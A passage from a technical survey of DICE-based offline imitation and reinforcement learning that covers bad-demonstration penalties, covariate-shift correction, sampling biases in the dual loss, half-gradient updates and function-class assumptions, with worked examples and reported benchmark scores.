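which has the form of DemoDICE's problem with a new reward. Two classifiers supply the two ratios. At $\alpha = 1$ the divergence term vanishes, and what is left is ordinary offline reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(d^G/d^B)$. The objective is then linear in $d$, so some deterministic policy is always among the solutions, and nothing rewards matching the expert's frequencies.

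Well before that point, the policy exaggerates the expert's preferences. Suppose the bad demonstrators in the three-state world choose R 90% of the time. The solution then picks L with probability 0.936 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.999 at $\alpha = 0.5$, while the expert picks it with probability 0.9. This is an improvement if the expert's occasional R is a mistake, but if the expert chooses R deliberately, the policy loses that behaviour. Even bad data split evenly between L and R raise the probability of L to 0.988 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The probability stays at 0.9 only if the bad data are identical to the expert's.

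The dual of this problem contains $\exp(\Psi/(1-\alpha))$, which becomes very large as $\alpha$ approaches 1. ContraDICE therefore replaces the exponential with a tangent line, which lies below it. Before the policy is optimised out, this makes the objective linear in $Q(s,a)$, the value function that ContraDICE fits in place of $\nu(s)$. The new objective is easier to train on, but it is a lower bound on the original objective, which $Q$ is supposed to minimise, so a small value of the bound doesn't guarantee a small value of the original.

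Subtracting a divergence has another weakness. KL has no upper limit, so a learner can lower its objective without end by favouring pairs absent from the bad data. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) points this out for the case where only the bad demonstrations have labels. It avoids the problem by treating the unlabelled data as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, subtracting an estimated share of the bad distribution, and matching what remains.

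### Expert actions in the wrong proportions

The data can need correcting even when every recorded action is the expert's. An engineer may ask an expert to label states that were not chosen by following the expert, or sensors in different rooms may record at different rates. The actions are then right, but the states appear in proportions $d_D(s)$ that differ from the expert's occupancy and may not match the occupancy of any policy. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a method called DrilDICE.

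A change to the three-state world shows why matching the recorded distribution is the wrong goal here. Suppose the expert still picks L with probability 0.9, but the data contain equal numbers of samples from the start, G and B. Cloning the samples from the start gives the right answer, 0.9. Choosing the occupancy nearest to the data in KL gives 0.555, because this pulls the policy towards spending as much time in B as in G. The penalties above held the policy to logs of doubtful behaviour, whereas matching would hold it here to sample proportions that are an accident of data collection.

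DrilDICE starts from cloning instead. Let $C_\pi(s)$ be the cloning loss of policy $\pi$ in state $s$. The quantity to minimise is the average of $C_\pi$ over the expert's states, which the learner cannot sample. It is no larger than the worst average over any set of distributions that includes the expert's, so the learner can minimise that worst case. If the set contains every distribution, the worst case puts all its mass on the single state with the highest loss. DrilDICE narrows the set with the flow constraint, which the expert's occupancy satisfies, and with a penalty on distance from the data:

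$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{d}[C_\pi(s)] - \alpha D_f(d\|d_D)\quad\text{subject to the flow constraint.}$$

For a given policy, the inner maximum plus the constant $\alpha D_f(d^E\|d_D)$ is an upper bound on the cloning loss on the expert's states, so lowering the maximum lowers this bound. The penalty discourages distributions far from $d_D$, because the loss under them would be estimated from few effective samples.

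The inner problem is a DICE problem in which the cloning loss takes the place of the reward. With the chi-squared function from the earlier table, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \max\Big(0,\; 1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(C_\pi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)\big)\Big).$$

The multiplier $\nu(s)$ now tracks the discounted future cloning loss. A recorded pair gets more weight if the policy copies the expert badly there or in later states the pair leads to. DrilDICE alternates between updating $\nu$ and cloning with the new weights, which change as the policy improves. When $\alpha$ is large, the loss has little effect and the weights approach those of the flow-constrained occupancy nearest to the data, while a small $\alpha$ moves them towards the occupancy with the highest cloning loss.

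The effect of using the worst case depends on how well the learner can enforce the flow constraint. Seo, Lee and colleagues assume a deterministic expert, so each recorded state comes with one action, and the weights can only redistribute mass among those state-action pairs. If the data include every state the expert visits, the expert's occupancy is the only one that uses only the recorded actions. The nearest and worst-case occupancies are then the same and give the correct weights, $d^E/d_D$. The two objectives can differ only when the constraint holds approximately, because some transitions are missing from the data or the learner has to estimate them from samples.

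## Errors from training the dual problem on samples

The derivations above use exact averages in the dual loss. In practice, a neural network represents the multiplier $\nu(s)$, and each training step estimates the averages from a batch of recorded transitions. Using sample averages usually adds only noise, which cancels over many steps, but it causes a systematic error when the average is inside a curved function. The KL version of the loss has two such averages, one over next states inside the exponential and one over the data inside the logarithm.

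### One recorded next state

The advantage $A_\nu(s,a)$ contains $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$, an average over possible next states. The logs hold only one next state for each recorded state-action pair, so the simplest implementation uses $\gamma\nu(s')$ instead. Because the exponential is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the exponential of this sampled advantage is too large on average whenever $\nu$ differs between the possible next states.

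In the three-state world, the SMODICE solution has $\nu$ equal to 0 at the start, 1.28 in G and $-2.01$ in B. If we add a third first move, K, which leads to G or B with equal probability, and the logs contain too few K moves to change $\nu$, the correct advantage of K is $0.9\times(1.28-2.01)/2 = -0.33$, which gives a weight of 0.72. But the recorded K moves that reached G get a weight of 3.17 and those that reached B get 0.163, an average of 1.67, so the clone picks K 2.3 times as often as it should. Recording more K moves doesn't help, because each one still comes with a single outcome.

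The sampled loss is the exact dual of a different problem, in which the learner assigns a separate weight to every transition $(s,a,s')$. This would be correct if the agent could choose the next state, rather than having it drawn from $K$. The error therefore favours risky actions that sometimes lead to good states. It disappears when $\nu$ is constant, as in DemoDICE with exact ratios and $\alpha=0$, but SMODICE works only if $\nu$ varies.

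Chi-squared has a milder form of the problem. Its loss contains $\frac{1}{2}(A_\nu+1)^2$, and the sampled square is on average too large by $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $\nu(s')$. The DualDICE objective of Nachum and colleagues also squares a difference containing an expected next value. An unbiased estimate of such a square needs two independent next states from the same state-action pair, so this is called the double-sampling problem. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, still treat it as a central obstacle to estimating a policy's return from logs.

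This error doesn't show up on most benchmark tasks because their simulators are deterministic or nearly so, which leaves little or no gap between the recorded next state and the expected one. Good scores on these tasks therefore don't show how a method would cope with random transitions, such as those caused by a gripper that sometimes slips.

One remedy is to fit another function, $Q(s,a)$, to the sampled targets by least squares:

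$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma\nu(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

The best $Q$ is the average of the targets, so the noise from single next states cancels before the exponential is applied. Another remedy uses the identity $\tfrac12x^2 = \max_\zeta\,[\zeta x-\tfrac12\zeta^2]$, where $\zeta(s,a)$ is a second learned function, often called a critic. The next state then enters linearly, so one sample is enough. The drawback is that training becomes a minimax problem, and Biswas, Li and Zhu warn that a critic from too small a class can miss errors.

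### Small batches

The KL loss takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. In the DemoDICE algorithm as Chu and colleagues write it, that average covers only the current batch. Each pair in the batch then contributes to the gradient with weight $\exp(A_\nu/(1+\alpha))$ divided by the batch mean of that exponential.

The problem is worst with a batch of one. The logarithm cancels the exponential, so the pair gets a weight of 1 whatever its advantage. Because the pool already satisfies the flow constraint, the loss averaged over the data is then the same for every $\nu$, and minimizing it cannot identify the correct one.

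Larger batches reduce the error, but more slowly when the important pairs are rarer. In the three-state pool where L makes up 1% of first moves, one pair in a hundred is L or G. Those pairs have a ratio of 90 and the others about 0.1, so correct weighting gives L and G 90% of the total weight. With batches of 64, more than half the batches contain no L or G, and their average share falls to 45%. With batches of 256 it is 81%. The flow stays balanced in this example because L and G have the same ratio. In a longer task, successive pairs have different ratios and the batch shrinks the larger ones more, so training shifts $\nu$ to correct an imbalance that does not exist in the data.

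Several remedies are in use:

- **Chi-squared.** The loss is a plain average, so a small batch adds noise but no bias. Its slower-growing weights also keep a few pairs from dominating. In exchange, many weights become exactly zero.
- **Gumbel regression.** This replaces the logarithm with plain averages, as in ReDICE. The exponential remains, though, so a single sample far above the fitted value can still dominate. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, whose lead authors are not those of DemoDICE, left out the results of one Gumbel-based method, XQL, at small $\alpha$ because it was numerically unstable.
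- **Clipping.** A cap on the weights stops a few samples from dominating but brings its own bias. In the pool with 1% L, a cap of 5, the value ISW-BC uses on Atari games, would make the clone pick L a third of the time instead of 90%.
- **Gradient penalties.** Kostrikov and colleagues penalise the slope of ValueDICE's $\nu$ network. This limits how far apart the exponents can get, but does not remove the bias.

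### Two gradients that can cancel

Even with unbiased estimates, the loss is awkward to minimise with a neural network. For one transition, the gradient of the curved term with respect to the network's parameters is

$$w\,\big(\gamma\nabla\nu(s') - \nabla\nu(s)\big),$$

where $w$ is the weight of the pair. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODICE*, call the part with $\nabla\nu(s)$ the forward gradient and the part with $\nabla\nu(s')$ the backward gradient. A descent step moves against the gradient, so the forward part raises the value of the current state, by more if the recorded action has a large advantage. The backward part lowers the value of the next state.

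Successive states in a robot's trajectory are similar, and a network gives similar states similar gradients. Suppose the network has two parameters, with $\nabla\nu(s) = (1, 0)$, $\nabla\nu(s') = (0.9, 0.436)$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Then $\gamma\nabla\nu(s') - \nabla\nu(s) = (-0.109,\ 0.432)$, so the update raises $\nu(s)$ by only 11% as much as it would without the $\nu(s')$ term.

Mao and colleagues found an example in offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards. OptiDICE uses the full dual loss, while Exponential Q-Learning (EQL) uses the same update without the backward gradient. EQL scores much higher, although in theory the backward gradient is necessary.

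Their method, ODICE, keeps the backward gradient but removes the component that interferes with the forward one:

$$\nabla^{\perp}\nu(s') = \nabla\nu(s') - \frac{\nabla\nu(s)^\top\nabla\nu(s')}{\|\nabla\nu(s)\|^2}\,\nabla\nu(s).$$

The update becomes $w\,(\gamma\eta\nabla^{\perp}\nu(s') - \nabla\nu(s))$, where $\eta$ scales the projected gradient. In the example, the projected gradient is $(0, 0.436)$. With $\eta=1$, the term in parentheses is $(-1,\ 0.432)$, which restores the full push on $\nu(s)$.

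Mao and colleagues prove that, to first order, the projected step leaves the forward part of the loss unchanged. They also prove that the whole loss on a transition falls if $\eta$ is large enough. If $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients and $k = \|\nabla\nu(s)\|/(\gamma\|\nabla\nu(s')\|)$, the condition is

$$\eta > \frac{k\cos\phi - k^2}{\sin^2\phi}.$$

When the two gradients have similar lengths, $k$ is about 1 or above, so the right-hand side is negative and any positive $\eta$ works. If the next state's gradient were twice as long, the same angle would require $\eta$ above 1.05. Under assumptions about the curvature of the network, a third theorem shows that the update reduces the cause of the conflict by making the gradients of successive states less alike.

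The projected update is no longer the gradient of the dual loss, so these theorems don't show that it reaches the dual solution. For example, in a lookup table, different states have separate parameters, so their gradients are already orthogonal and the projection matters only for a state that leads to itself. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the forward gradient alone, and $\eta=1$ gives nearly the full gradient. Intermediate values lead to solutions between those of the two gradients, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' conclusion about the solution ODICE reaches.

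The measured gains are modest. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets with rewards, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level, ODICE averages 84.4 on nine walking and running datasets, 75.5 on six ant mazes and 71.2 on three kitchen tasks. SQL, a strong method that uses only the forward gradient, averages 83.2, 71.8 and 72.1. These comparisons are between whole algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of the projection. Mao and colleagues also report greater robustness when imitating a single expert trajectory, where the policy is more likely to meet unfamiliar states. *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (2024) adopts the update for DILO, which learns from expert data without actions and uses a value function that takes two successive states as input.

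### What the half-gradient update converges to

The more common fix is to drop the backward gradient altogether. This is the half-gradient, or semi-gradient, update, and most deep reinforcement learning uses something like it. Kim and colleagues analyse a version they call SemiDICE, which alternates the regression for $Q$ above with

$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\Big[\nu(s) + \alpha f^*\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big],$$

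where the weights in $f^*$ cannot be negative. This loss also pushes down $\nu$ at every recorded state instead of only at start states. With $Q$ held fixed, each state is a separate problem, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_a \pi^U(a|s)\,w(s,a) = 1 \quad\text{in every state.}$$

The weights average to one within each state, so they are a ratio of policies, $\pi^*(a|s)/\pi^U(a|s)$, and don't measure how often the new policy visits the state. The backward gradient is the inflow term in the derivative of the dual loss, and the flow constraint came from that term. Without it, $\nu$ no longer enforces the constraint.

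In the three-state world, suppose the policy picks L with probability 0.9. Its policy ratios are 3.6 on L, 0.133 on R, and 1 on both G and B, where there is no choice of action. After weighting by these ratios, 22.5% of the data is in G, the same share as in the pool, while the policy spends 81% of its time there. An estimate of the policy's return from these weights would be far too low if G is the state with the reward.

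Weighted cloning uses only the relative weights within a state, so in that sense it still works. In imitation, however, the half-gradient also changes which policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues show that the update approximately solves a problem that penalises unusual actions at each step but not unusual states. DemoDICE's reward and penalty add up to $-\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^E)$ only if the penalty covers both actions and states. In the three-state world with $\alpha=0$, the half-gradient version of DemoDICE collects the reward of G for the rest of the episode but incurs a penalty only for the single choice at the start. The log odds of L are $\log\tfrac13 + 10\log 27\approx 32$, so the clone always picks L, while the expert picks it 90% of the time. The difference would not show with a deterministic expert.

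Kim and colleagues tested the theory on small random decision problems, averaging over 300 runs. OptiDICE, which uses the full gradient, satisfied the flow constraint, while SemiDICE, SQL and XQL violated it and satisfied the condition for policy ratios instead. After tuning, the methods achieved similar returns, so the half-gradient did not hurt performance on these small problems, but it made return estimates much less accurate. On three simulated robots, the root-mean-square error of SemiDICE's estimates was between 88 and 112.

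Researchers disagree about whether policy ratios are good weights for cloning. With chi-squared, the full solution can give zero weight to every recorded action in a state, which leaves the policy with no training signal there. Policy ratios always keep at least one action per state, and Kim and colleagues give this as one reason the half-gradient succeeds on large tasks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, consider it a flaw because the policy also learns from states that a good agent never visits, and a network can carry over what it learns there to similar states. Having a training signal in every state matters more if the policy often strays from the expert's path, while excluding states that a good agent never visits matters more if bad data dominate the logs.

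### Recovering the occupancy ratio

Both groups repair the ratio in the same way, using its factorisation into a state ratio and a policy ratio, $w(s,a)=w(s)\,w(a|s)$. The half-gradient supplies $w(a|s)$, which fixes the policy, and the flow constraint then determines how often that policy visits each state. Finding $w(s)$ is another DICE problem with its own multiplier $\mu(s)$:

$$\min_\mu\;(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\mu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^U}\Big[f^*\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^U}\big[w(a|s)(\gamma\mathbb{E}[\mu(s')]-\mu(s))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

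The curved function now contains averages over both actions and next states, so estimating it from one sample would be even worse than before. Xu and colleagues avoid this with an auxiliary function $W(s)$:

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[f(W(s)) - w(a|s)\,(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s))\,W(s)\big].$$

The sampled quantities appear only linearly in the objective, so estimating it from single samples introduces no bias. At the minimum, $f'(W)$ equals the inner average, and $\max(0,W)$ is the state ratio. Kim and colleagues instead fit the inner average by least squares, and prove that the resulting problem has the same optimum.

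In the three-state world, this procedure would return state ratios of 1 at the start, 3.6 in G and 0.133 in B. Multiplying them by the policy ratios gives the expert ratio on all four pairs. On the three robots, Kim and colleagues' version reduced the error in return estimates to 9–26, compared with 21–163 for DualDICE.

### Iterative Dual RL

Xu and colleagues started from an experiment close to ISW-BC with a threshold, using D4RL datasets as the unlabelled data and a separate expert dataset as the positives. The method beat ReBRAC and ODICE, two of the strongest offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards. The comparison is uneven because only the classifier saw expert data. They use the result as an upper target because it shows how well weighted cloning works when the weights are right.

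They conclude that existing dual methods miss this target because the half-gradient yields a policy ratio and the penalty keeps even a correct occupancy ratio close to the logged data. Their method, Iterative Dual RL (IDRL), addresses both problems.

1. Run the half-gradient method with chi-squared to get a policy ratio.
2. Recover the state ratio and multiply the two.
3. Discard every transition whose weight is zero.
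4. Repeat on the remaining data, then clone with the last set of weights.

Filtering with the policy ratio would be simpler, but it can remove a transition from the middle of a trajectory. The transition before it then leads to a state with no recorded transition out of it, and training tends to overestimate that state's value.

Xu and colleagues prove that each round yields data with at least as high a return as the round before. The old distribution is always an available solution with zero penalty, so the new one must do at least as well. The proof assumes that each round penalizes deviation from the previous round's reweighted distribution. The algorithm instead deletes some transitions and keeps the rest at their original frequencies, so the theorem applies only approximately.

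The table compares average scores on the same D4RL groups.

| | Walking and running | Ant mazes | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL (half-gradient) | 77.8 | 63.8 | 53.4 |
| SQL (half-gradient) | 83.2 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| ODICE | 84.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| IDRL, one round | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| IDRL, filtering by policy ratio | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
| IDRL, full method | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |

The full method scores highest, but one round with the corrected ratio does worse than SQL, which has no correction. The corrected ratio seems to help as a filter rather than as a set of cloning weights. In a second test, Xu and colleagues built datasets of a million transitions, with 1%, 5% or 10% from an expert and the rest random. Three rounds of IDRL beat plain cloning and two reweighting methods. They acknowledge that the extra rounds take longer to train and that filtering a small dataset may leave too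 little to learn from.

IDRL maximises a recorded reward, and its logic does not directly apply to copying a stochastic expert. DemoDICE with $\alpha=0$ and exact ratios already returns the expert's occupancy. A second round with the same reward and the penalty measured from that occupancy would multiply the odds of L by 27 again, raising its probability from the expert's 0.9 to 0.996.

### How fast gradient descent converges

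The earlier guarantee that gradient descent on the DemoDICE loss converges, given finitely many states and exact averages, comes from Chu and colleagues' analysis of AdaptDICE. They designed AdaptDICE for a learner whose body differs from that of a well-recorded "source" robot.

AdaptDICE first runs DemoDICE on the source robot's data. It then learns two maps that translate the target robot's states and actions into the source robot's, by making the source's value function satisfy the Bellman equation on the target's data as nearly as possible. The cloning weight is a mixture,

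$$w = \beta\,w_{\text{src}} + (1-\beta)\,w_{\text{tar}},$$

of the source's weight at the translated pair and a DemoDICE weight fitted on the target's own data. The error of the mixture is at most the same mixture of the two errors, so putting all the weight on the more accurate source would match the better of the two. The true errors are unknown, however. In practice Chu and colleagues measure the target's error by how much its weights changed since the last step, which makes an estimate that has stopped moving look accurate even if it is wrong.

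The convergence theorem concerns $w_{\text{tar}}$. Let $D$ be the distance from the initial $\nu$ to the nearest minimiser. The proof has three steps.

1. The DemoDICE loss is convex, and its curvature is at most $L_f = (1+\gamma)^2/(1+\alpha)$. Gradient descent with step size $1/L_f$ therefore brings the loss within $2L_fD^2/t$ of its minimum after $t$ steps.
2. Assume the loss exceeds its minimum by at least $\tfrac c2$ times the squared distance from the minimisers. Then $\nu$ is within $2D\sqrt{L_f/(ct)}$ of the solution.
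3. An error in $\nu$ changes each advantage by at most $1+\gamma$ times as much, and the exponential turns this into a relative error in the weight.

The result is

$$|w^{(t)}-w^*| \;\le\; w^*\,\frac{C_wD}{\sqrt t}\,\exp\Big(\frac{C_wD}{\sqrt t}\Big),\qquad C_w = \frac{2(1+\gamma)\sqrt{L_f}}{\sqrt c\,(1+\alpha)}.$$

The growth assumption cannot hold for every $\nu$, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials grows only linearly far from the minimum. But gradient descent never moves farther from the minimiser here, so we need the assumption only within distance $D$ of it, where it holds for some $c$ if every state appears in the data.

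The theorem's rate is pessimistic, because convexity and the growth assumption together imply that the loss gap shrinks by a constant factor, $1-c/(4L_f)$, at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0$, $c=0.1$ and $D=1$, the theorem guarantees a relative error below 10% after about 63,000 steps, while this geometric rate guarantees it after about 1,400.

In both bounds, $t$ counts gradient steps, not samples. The theorem also takes the reward $r$ as given. On a finite dataset, gradient descent converges at the same speed to the minimiser of the loss defined by the samples, which includes any next-state bias and any classifier error.

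## The choice of function class

The formulas above let every function take any value at every state or state-action pair. A neural network trained on samples cannot do this, so guarantees usually assume realisability, which means that the function class contains the function the method is meant to find. A larger class makes this assumption more likely to hold, but a large enough class also contains functions that fit the recorded samples perfectly and are useless elsewhere. This trade-off differs for the classifier, the multiplier and the policy.

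### A classifier that memorises its labels

Suppose the classifier has one free parameter for every state-action pair. Li and colleagues prove that ISW-BC with a threshold of $\delta=0$ then returns the same policy as cloning the expert data alone, however many unlabelled recordings it has. Let $\hat d^E$ and $\hat d^U$ be the share of each pair in the recorded expert data and in the recorded pool. Each pair is a separate problem, so the best classifier has the same form as before, with recorded shares in place of true distributions:

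$$c = \frac{\hat d^E}{\hat d^E+\hat d^U}, \qquad w = \frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\hat d^E}{\hat d^U}.$$

Putting this weight into the cloning objective gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\hat d^U\,\frac{\hat d^E}{\hat d^U}\,\log\pi(a|s) = \sum_{s,a}\hat d^E\log\pi(a|s),$$

which is the objective for cloning the expert data. A pair that appears only in the unlabelled data has $\hat d^E=0$ and so a weight of zero, even if the expert would often choose it.

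Suppose there are five demonstrations in the three-state world, four of L and one of R, and the usual pool of 250 L moves and 750 R moves. The fitted ratio is 3.2 for L and 0.267 for R. The weighted counts are 800 and 200, so the cloned policy picks L with probability 0.8, as often as the demonstrations do. The earlier calculations recovered 0.9 because they used the true ratio, which a table cannot learn from five demonstrations. ISW-BC therefore gains from unlabelled data only if its classifier cannot fit its training labels perfectly.

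The zero-weight pairs also get zero DICE weight, even with the flow constraint, because DemoDICE's reward is the logarithm of the ratio, which is minus infinity at these pairs.

A neural network can fail in the same way without a parameter for every pair. A robot's recordings almost never contain the same state and action twice, so a large enough network can give every demonstration a high output and every unlabelled pair an output near zero. The failure develops gradually. An unlabelled pair with log odds $z$ has loss $\log(1+e^z)$, so if the network can move $z$ freely, gradient descent lowers it without end. Starting from $z=0$ with small steps, the weight $e^z$ is 0.11 once the step sizes add up to 10, and 0.010 once they add up to 100.

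Early stopping relies on this slow decline. A network usually fits patterns shared by many pairs before it fits individual pairs, so for a period the bad pairs may have lost their weight while the good unlabelled pairs still have theirs. The learner has no labels to show when this period ends.

A gradient penalty instead acts on the function's slope. In the dataset with one labelled trajectory out of sixteen, a memorising classifier outputs 0.94 on the demonstrations and 0 on everything else. If the output's slope cannot exceed 1, a pair at distance 0.1 from such a demonstration must have an output of at least 0.84, and so a weight of at least 5.3. The classifier would settle on a lower output for both, since the true weight there is 1.45. Distance depends on the units of each input, and Li and colleagues normalise the states before training, which they call crucial for satisfactory performance.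 Their default penalty coefficient is 8. In an earlier version of the same work, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), Li, Xu and colleagues varied this coefficient on four simulated robots and found the penalty crucial for their method. They saw a similar effect for DemoDICE.

A cruder method is to set a lower limit on the weights. For Atari games with corrupted actions, Li and colleagues keep every weight between 0.2 and 5. Applied to the memorised weights in the sixteen-trajectory dataset, these limits would give the labelled trajectory a weight of 5 and the other fifteen 0.2 each. This would keep the hidden expert trajectories in use, but the five trajectories with random actions would also carry 12.5% of the total weight, compared with 31% under plain cloning of the pool.

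The size of the classifier also matters in ways the theory does not predict. On Atari, Li and colleagues got the best results with one hidden layer when the unlabelled data came from the log of a training run, and with three layers when some actions were random. They have no good explanation for the difference.

### A classifier with shared features

Li and colleagues also give a condition under which a classifier does use the unlabelled data. Each state-action pair has a fixed vector of features $\phi(s,a)$, with fewer features than there are pairs, and the classifier's log odds are the inner product $\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$. The expert is deterministic. A recorded pair counts as expert-like if it is a demonstration, or if the expert visits its state and takes the recorded action there.

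Their separability assumption is that some parameter vector gives positive log odds to every expert-like pair and negative log odds to every other recorded pair. For any $\theta$, the margin is the gap between the two groups:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \min_{\text{expert-like}}\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle - \max_{\text{other}}\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle.$$

Let $\bar\theta$ be the unit vector with the largest margin. The learner cannot fit $\bar\theta$ because it doesn't know which unlabelled pairs are expert-like, and it trains on labels that mark all of them as negative. Instead, it gets the vector $\theta^*$ that minimises the classifier's loss $\ell$. This vector may not have a positive margin. If it does, every expert-like pair has a larger weight than every other pair. Two lemmas relate $\theta^*$ to $\bar\theta$.

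The first lemma bounds how fast the margin can fall. Take the lowest-scoring expert-like pair and the highest-scoring other pair under $\theta^*$, and let $D_\phi$ be the distance between their feature vectors. The difference between their scores is $\Delta(\theta^*)$, while $\bar\theta$ separates the same two pairs by at least $\Delta(\bar\theta)$. Scores are linear in the parameters, so

$$\Delta(\bar\theta)-\Delta(\theta^*) \le D_\phi\,\|\bar\theta-\theta^*\|.$$

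The other lemma bounds that distance. If the recorded feature vectors span all the feature dimensions, the loss curves upwards in every direction, and for some $\tau>0$

$$\ell(\bar\theta) \ge \ell(\theta^*) + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\|\bar\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

Combining the two, the margin of $\theta^*$ is positive whenever

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\ell(\bar\theta)-\ell(\theta^*))}{\tau}} < \frac{\Delta(\bar\theta)}{D_\phi}.$$

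In words, the vector that separates the pairs correctly must fit the wrong labels almost as well as the trained classifier does.

The earlier example with four pairs satisfies the condition. Its good unlabelled pair is at $(-\tfrac12,0)$ and its bad one is at $(0,-\tfrac12)$, 0.707 apart. The best separating vector, $\bar\theta=(-0.707,\,0.707)$, has a margin of 0.707, so the right-hand side is 1. Its loss is 1.309, compared with 1.287 for the trained vector $(-0.310,\,0.993)$, so with $\tau\approx0.163$ the left-hand side is about 0.52. The trained classifier's margin is 0.65.

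The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. If the unlabelled data contained a hundred copies of the good pair, the second coefficient of the trained vector would grow to about 4.0. The vector would then be more than 3 away from $\bar\theta$, so the condition would fail. The ranking would still be right, with a weight of 1.01 for the good pair and 0.13 for the bad one. Much of the failure comes from comparing the trained vector with a vector of length one, even though the length of a parameter vector doesn't affect the ranking.

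The theorem assumes good features but gives no way to find them. A separate indicator for every pair would satisfy separability, but training would then drive the log odds of all unlabelled pairs, good and bad, to minus infinity. A learner also cannot check separability or choose the right threshold $\delta$, because both require knowing which unlabelled pairs are expert-like.

The conclusion also concerns only the order of the weights, not their size. Order is enough for a deterministic expert, because each expert state has one right action and the threshold removes the others. But the expert in the three-state world takes both L and R, and even a correct order would not determine how often to choose each.

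### How much of the flow constraint the multiplier enforces

The multiplier $\nu(s)$ penalises violations of the flow constraint, so the class it comes from determines which violations it can penalise. Suppose the class contains only constants. With $\nu(s)=C$, the penalty term becomes

$$C\Big[(1-\gamma) + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d(s,a) - \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\Big] = C\,(1-\gamma)\big(1-\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[w]\big).$$

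All that remains of the constraint is that the weights average to one. DemoDICE with $\alpha=0$ is then the same method as ISW-BC.

Richer classes restore more of the constraint. If $\nu$ is a combination of basis functions $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_K$ with free coefficients, setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[w(s,a)\,(\psi_k(s)-\gamma\,\psi_k(s'))\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\psi_k(s)].$$

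Each basis function gives one such equation, and a violation that satisfies all of them incurs no penalty. In the three-state world, the faulty estimate has a ratio of 2 on L instead of 3.6, and direct weighting with it gives L probability 0.83. Adding a function that is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere to the constants raises this probability to 0.895, the same as with the full constraint. Adding a function that is 1 in B instead leaves it at 0.83, because the faulty estimate is consistent at B.

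At the other extreme, a multiplier with a free value for every state fails when no state appears twice. Each recorded state then has one recorded action and one recorded next state. Suppose the start states are the first states of the recordings, and each recording ends in an absorbing state. The flow constraint on the sample fixes the mass of every first state, and the mass of each later state is $\gamma$ times the mass of the one before. Every trajectory therefore gets the same total weight, whatever the classifier's reward, provided the reward is finite. The method then clones the whole pool, bad data included, with later steps counting for less. A classifier that memorises its training data has the opposite effect and excludes all the unlabelled data.

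Smoothness also helps here because it lets nearby states share flow. Limiting the slope of $\nu$ to at most $k$ turns the exact constraint into a penalty of $k$ times the Wasserstein distance between inflow and outflow. Gradient penalties on the multiplier, such as the one in ValueDICE, have roughly this effect.

### Which functions the classes must contain

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, worked out what a DICE-style method needs from its classes. Their method, PRO-RL (Primal-dual Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning), learns from recorded rewards. It chooses the weight from a class $\mathcal W$ and the multiplier from a class $\mathcal V$:

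$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\min_{\nu\in\mathcal V}\;(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[w\,A_\nu-\alpha f(w)\big].$$

Because $w$ is a separate function, the next state enters linearly, and a single recorded next state causes no bias. Let $\nu^*$ and $w^*$ be the exact solution of the regularised problem. The main assumptions are:

- **Coverage.** The solution's occupancy is at most $B$ times the data distribution at every pair. The data need not cover any other policy.
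- **Realisability.** $\mathcal V$ contains $\nu^*$ and $\mathcal W$ contains $w^*$.

The functions must also be bounded, and $f$ must be strongly convex with a bounded derivative between 0 and $B$. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the relevant quantities. Earlier guarantees for fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline method, require the data to cover every candidate policy. They also require Bellman completeness, meaning that a Bellman update of any function in the class stays in the class. Adding a function to a class can break completeness but not realisability.

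A multiplier class containing only $\nu^*$ is enough in principle. With $\nu=\nu^*$, each state-action pair contributes $wA_{\nu^*}-\alpha f(w)$, which is strictly concave in $w$ and so has a single maximum, at $w^*$. A large class without $\nu^*$ is not guaranteed to recover $w^*$, even if it enforces many flow equations.

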